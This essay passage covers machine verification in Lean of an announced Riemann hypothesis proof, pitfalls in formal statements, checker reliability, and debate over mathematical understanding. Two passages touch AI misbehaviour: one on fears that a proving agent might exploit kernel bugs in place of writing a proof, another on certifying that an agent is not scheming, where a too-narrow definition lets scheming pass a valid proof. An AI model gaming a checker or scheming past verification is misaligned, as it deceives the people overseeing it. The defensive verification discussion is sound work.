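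Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long some of the checks took. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. With a third checker, five of the 175,187 files hit a step limit, then passed when Sutherland raised it.

A person spending ten seconds on each line of Lean would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. This understates the job, because many lines are short commands that stand for long chains of steps. The file that the checkers process includes those steps and is about 62 gigabytes. Reading it nonstop at 25 characters a second would take 78 years.

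On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two editions of a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 47,000 hours |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 833 hours |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 211 hours |

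Less than a week of rewriting cut the 47,000 hours by more than 99%, so most of that time came from how the first version was written. One person could read the compact edition in about five weeks. But the edition meant for readers is four times as long, so the number of hours is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to follow.

People already understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

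1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. Analysis shows that a zero too far to the right would conflict with that limit.
3. A known symmetry of zeta then forces all the zeros in question onto a single line.

The last two stages use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and derived the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proved. Mathematicians needed only a day to learn that the proof was right, but it is much too early to tell whether they will come to understand the rest of it.

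### Checking that it is the right theorem

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. A person still has to read the statement and understand it well enough to judge whether it is the intended one.

This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

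for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The Riemann hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known are zeros of the zeta function. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library fills one in.

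A contributor added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib "just for fun", years before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the later project that developed the theory around it. Because the statement came before the proof, nobody could have tailored it to Claude's argument, and experts had plenty of time to look for mistakes in it. They also had much less to check than the full proof. In Sutherland's log, the proof's five main theorems, stated without their proofs, depend on 51,692 definitions and results, compared with nearly 1.5 million for the full proof.

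It is easy to get a statement wrong, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would qualify. The statement would then be true only because it covered no cases, and the kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

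Definitions cause more trouble than single lines. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The classification says that every such group is on a certain list. The definitions needed to state it precisely, including those of the exceptional "sporadic" groups, take up about 5,600 lines. One qualified person reading a line a minute would need about 93 hours to get through them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

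He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But if the list included extra groups, or if the definition of a simple group was too narrow, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and could still have a valid proof. So people still have to read the definitions.

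### Bugs in the checker

People also have to decide whether to trust the kernel. This became a bigger worry in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. According to Breitner, a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers followed. Some people feared that an AI told to prove something would find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked, but Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

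The usual protection is to use several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner mentions a public collection of 36. But a flaw in Lean's logic itself could make them all wrong, just as ten safety papers could all rely on one false theory. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. The communities ran it on the Riemann proof too. They also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no working code, so malicious instructions in the original files couldn't run.

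Some doubt always remains, because something has to check the proof about con-leche too. But people can spend as long as they like examining a checker, and what they learn applies to every proof it checks, whereas time spent on a human referee's report helps with only one paper.

### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by its AI. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's proof-checking kernel would have rejected the faulty step if there had been code covering that part of the argument.

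However, Lean code didn't guarantee that a paper's main claim was correct. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a hurried reader could assume that it did. In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done all the necessary checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

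Some of those checks need a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to vouch for the proof until he could see it compile, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. It is awkward for an independent check to rely on a machine supplied by the company that produced the proof, but anyone with a similar machine could repeat it.

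The roughly 400 manuscripts without code need human referees or someone to formalize them. At 40 hours each, refereeing them all would take about 16,000 hours. This is the shortage of time that Shlegeris describes, but in this subject people know exactly how to remove it.

### Knowing that it is true

Many mathematicians think that checking proofs misses the main purpose of mathematics, which is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until they could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced verdicts of true or false will damage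 this process, and they think AI's ideas will never reach their full potential unless people are willing to develop them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He thinks mathematicians will be able to do more by building on machine-checked proofs. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan accepts the medallists' distinction between understanding and results, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades.

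For verification, Nguyen has the better argument. The medallists don't claim that a checked proof might be false, and someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true needs only the certificate. But someone has to read the formal statement, and that person needs to know what a zeta function or a sporadic group is. Future theorems will also need definitions that nobody has written yet. If AI writes those too, and people no longer understand the subject well enough to notice a bad one, machine checking will lose much of its value. Perhaps partly for this reason, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

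### Work with no theorem to prove

In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most work can't be tested this way. A formal proof, like a completed Sudoku, is easy to check because success is defined exactly.

Bun shows how hard it can be to write a specification. The obvious choice is to require that the new program do the same thing as the old one on every input, but the old program had many bugs, and a proof would guarantee that the new one had them too. The alternative is to specify everything the program should do, including how it should work with other people's software. Somebody would have to check that description, which could be enormous, and Kelley could object to whatever it left out.

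Smaller statements are more realistic to prove. "The program never uses memory after releasing it" is precise, and a proof of it could have ruled out the bug with the communication channel. But the proof would have to include an accurate description of how the library closes channels. If whoever wrote that description didn't know about the delay, the theorem wouldn't apply to the real library.

A safety assessment of a new AI agent is much further from this form. Researchers could try to define scheming as a pattern in the billions of numbers inside the agent, then ask another AI to prove that the pattern isn't there. A kernel could check whether the proof was valid, but people would still have to decide whether the pattern is what they mean by scheming. That task is fuzzy, and experts could all make the same mistake on it. If their definition were too narrow, the agent could be scheming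 even though the proof was valid, and a judge could study the proof for years without finding an error.
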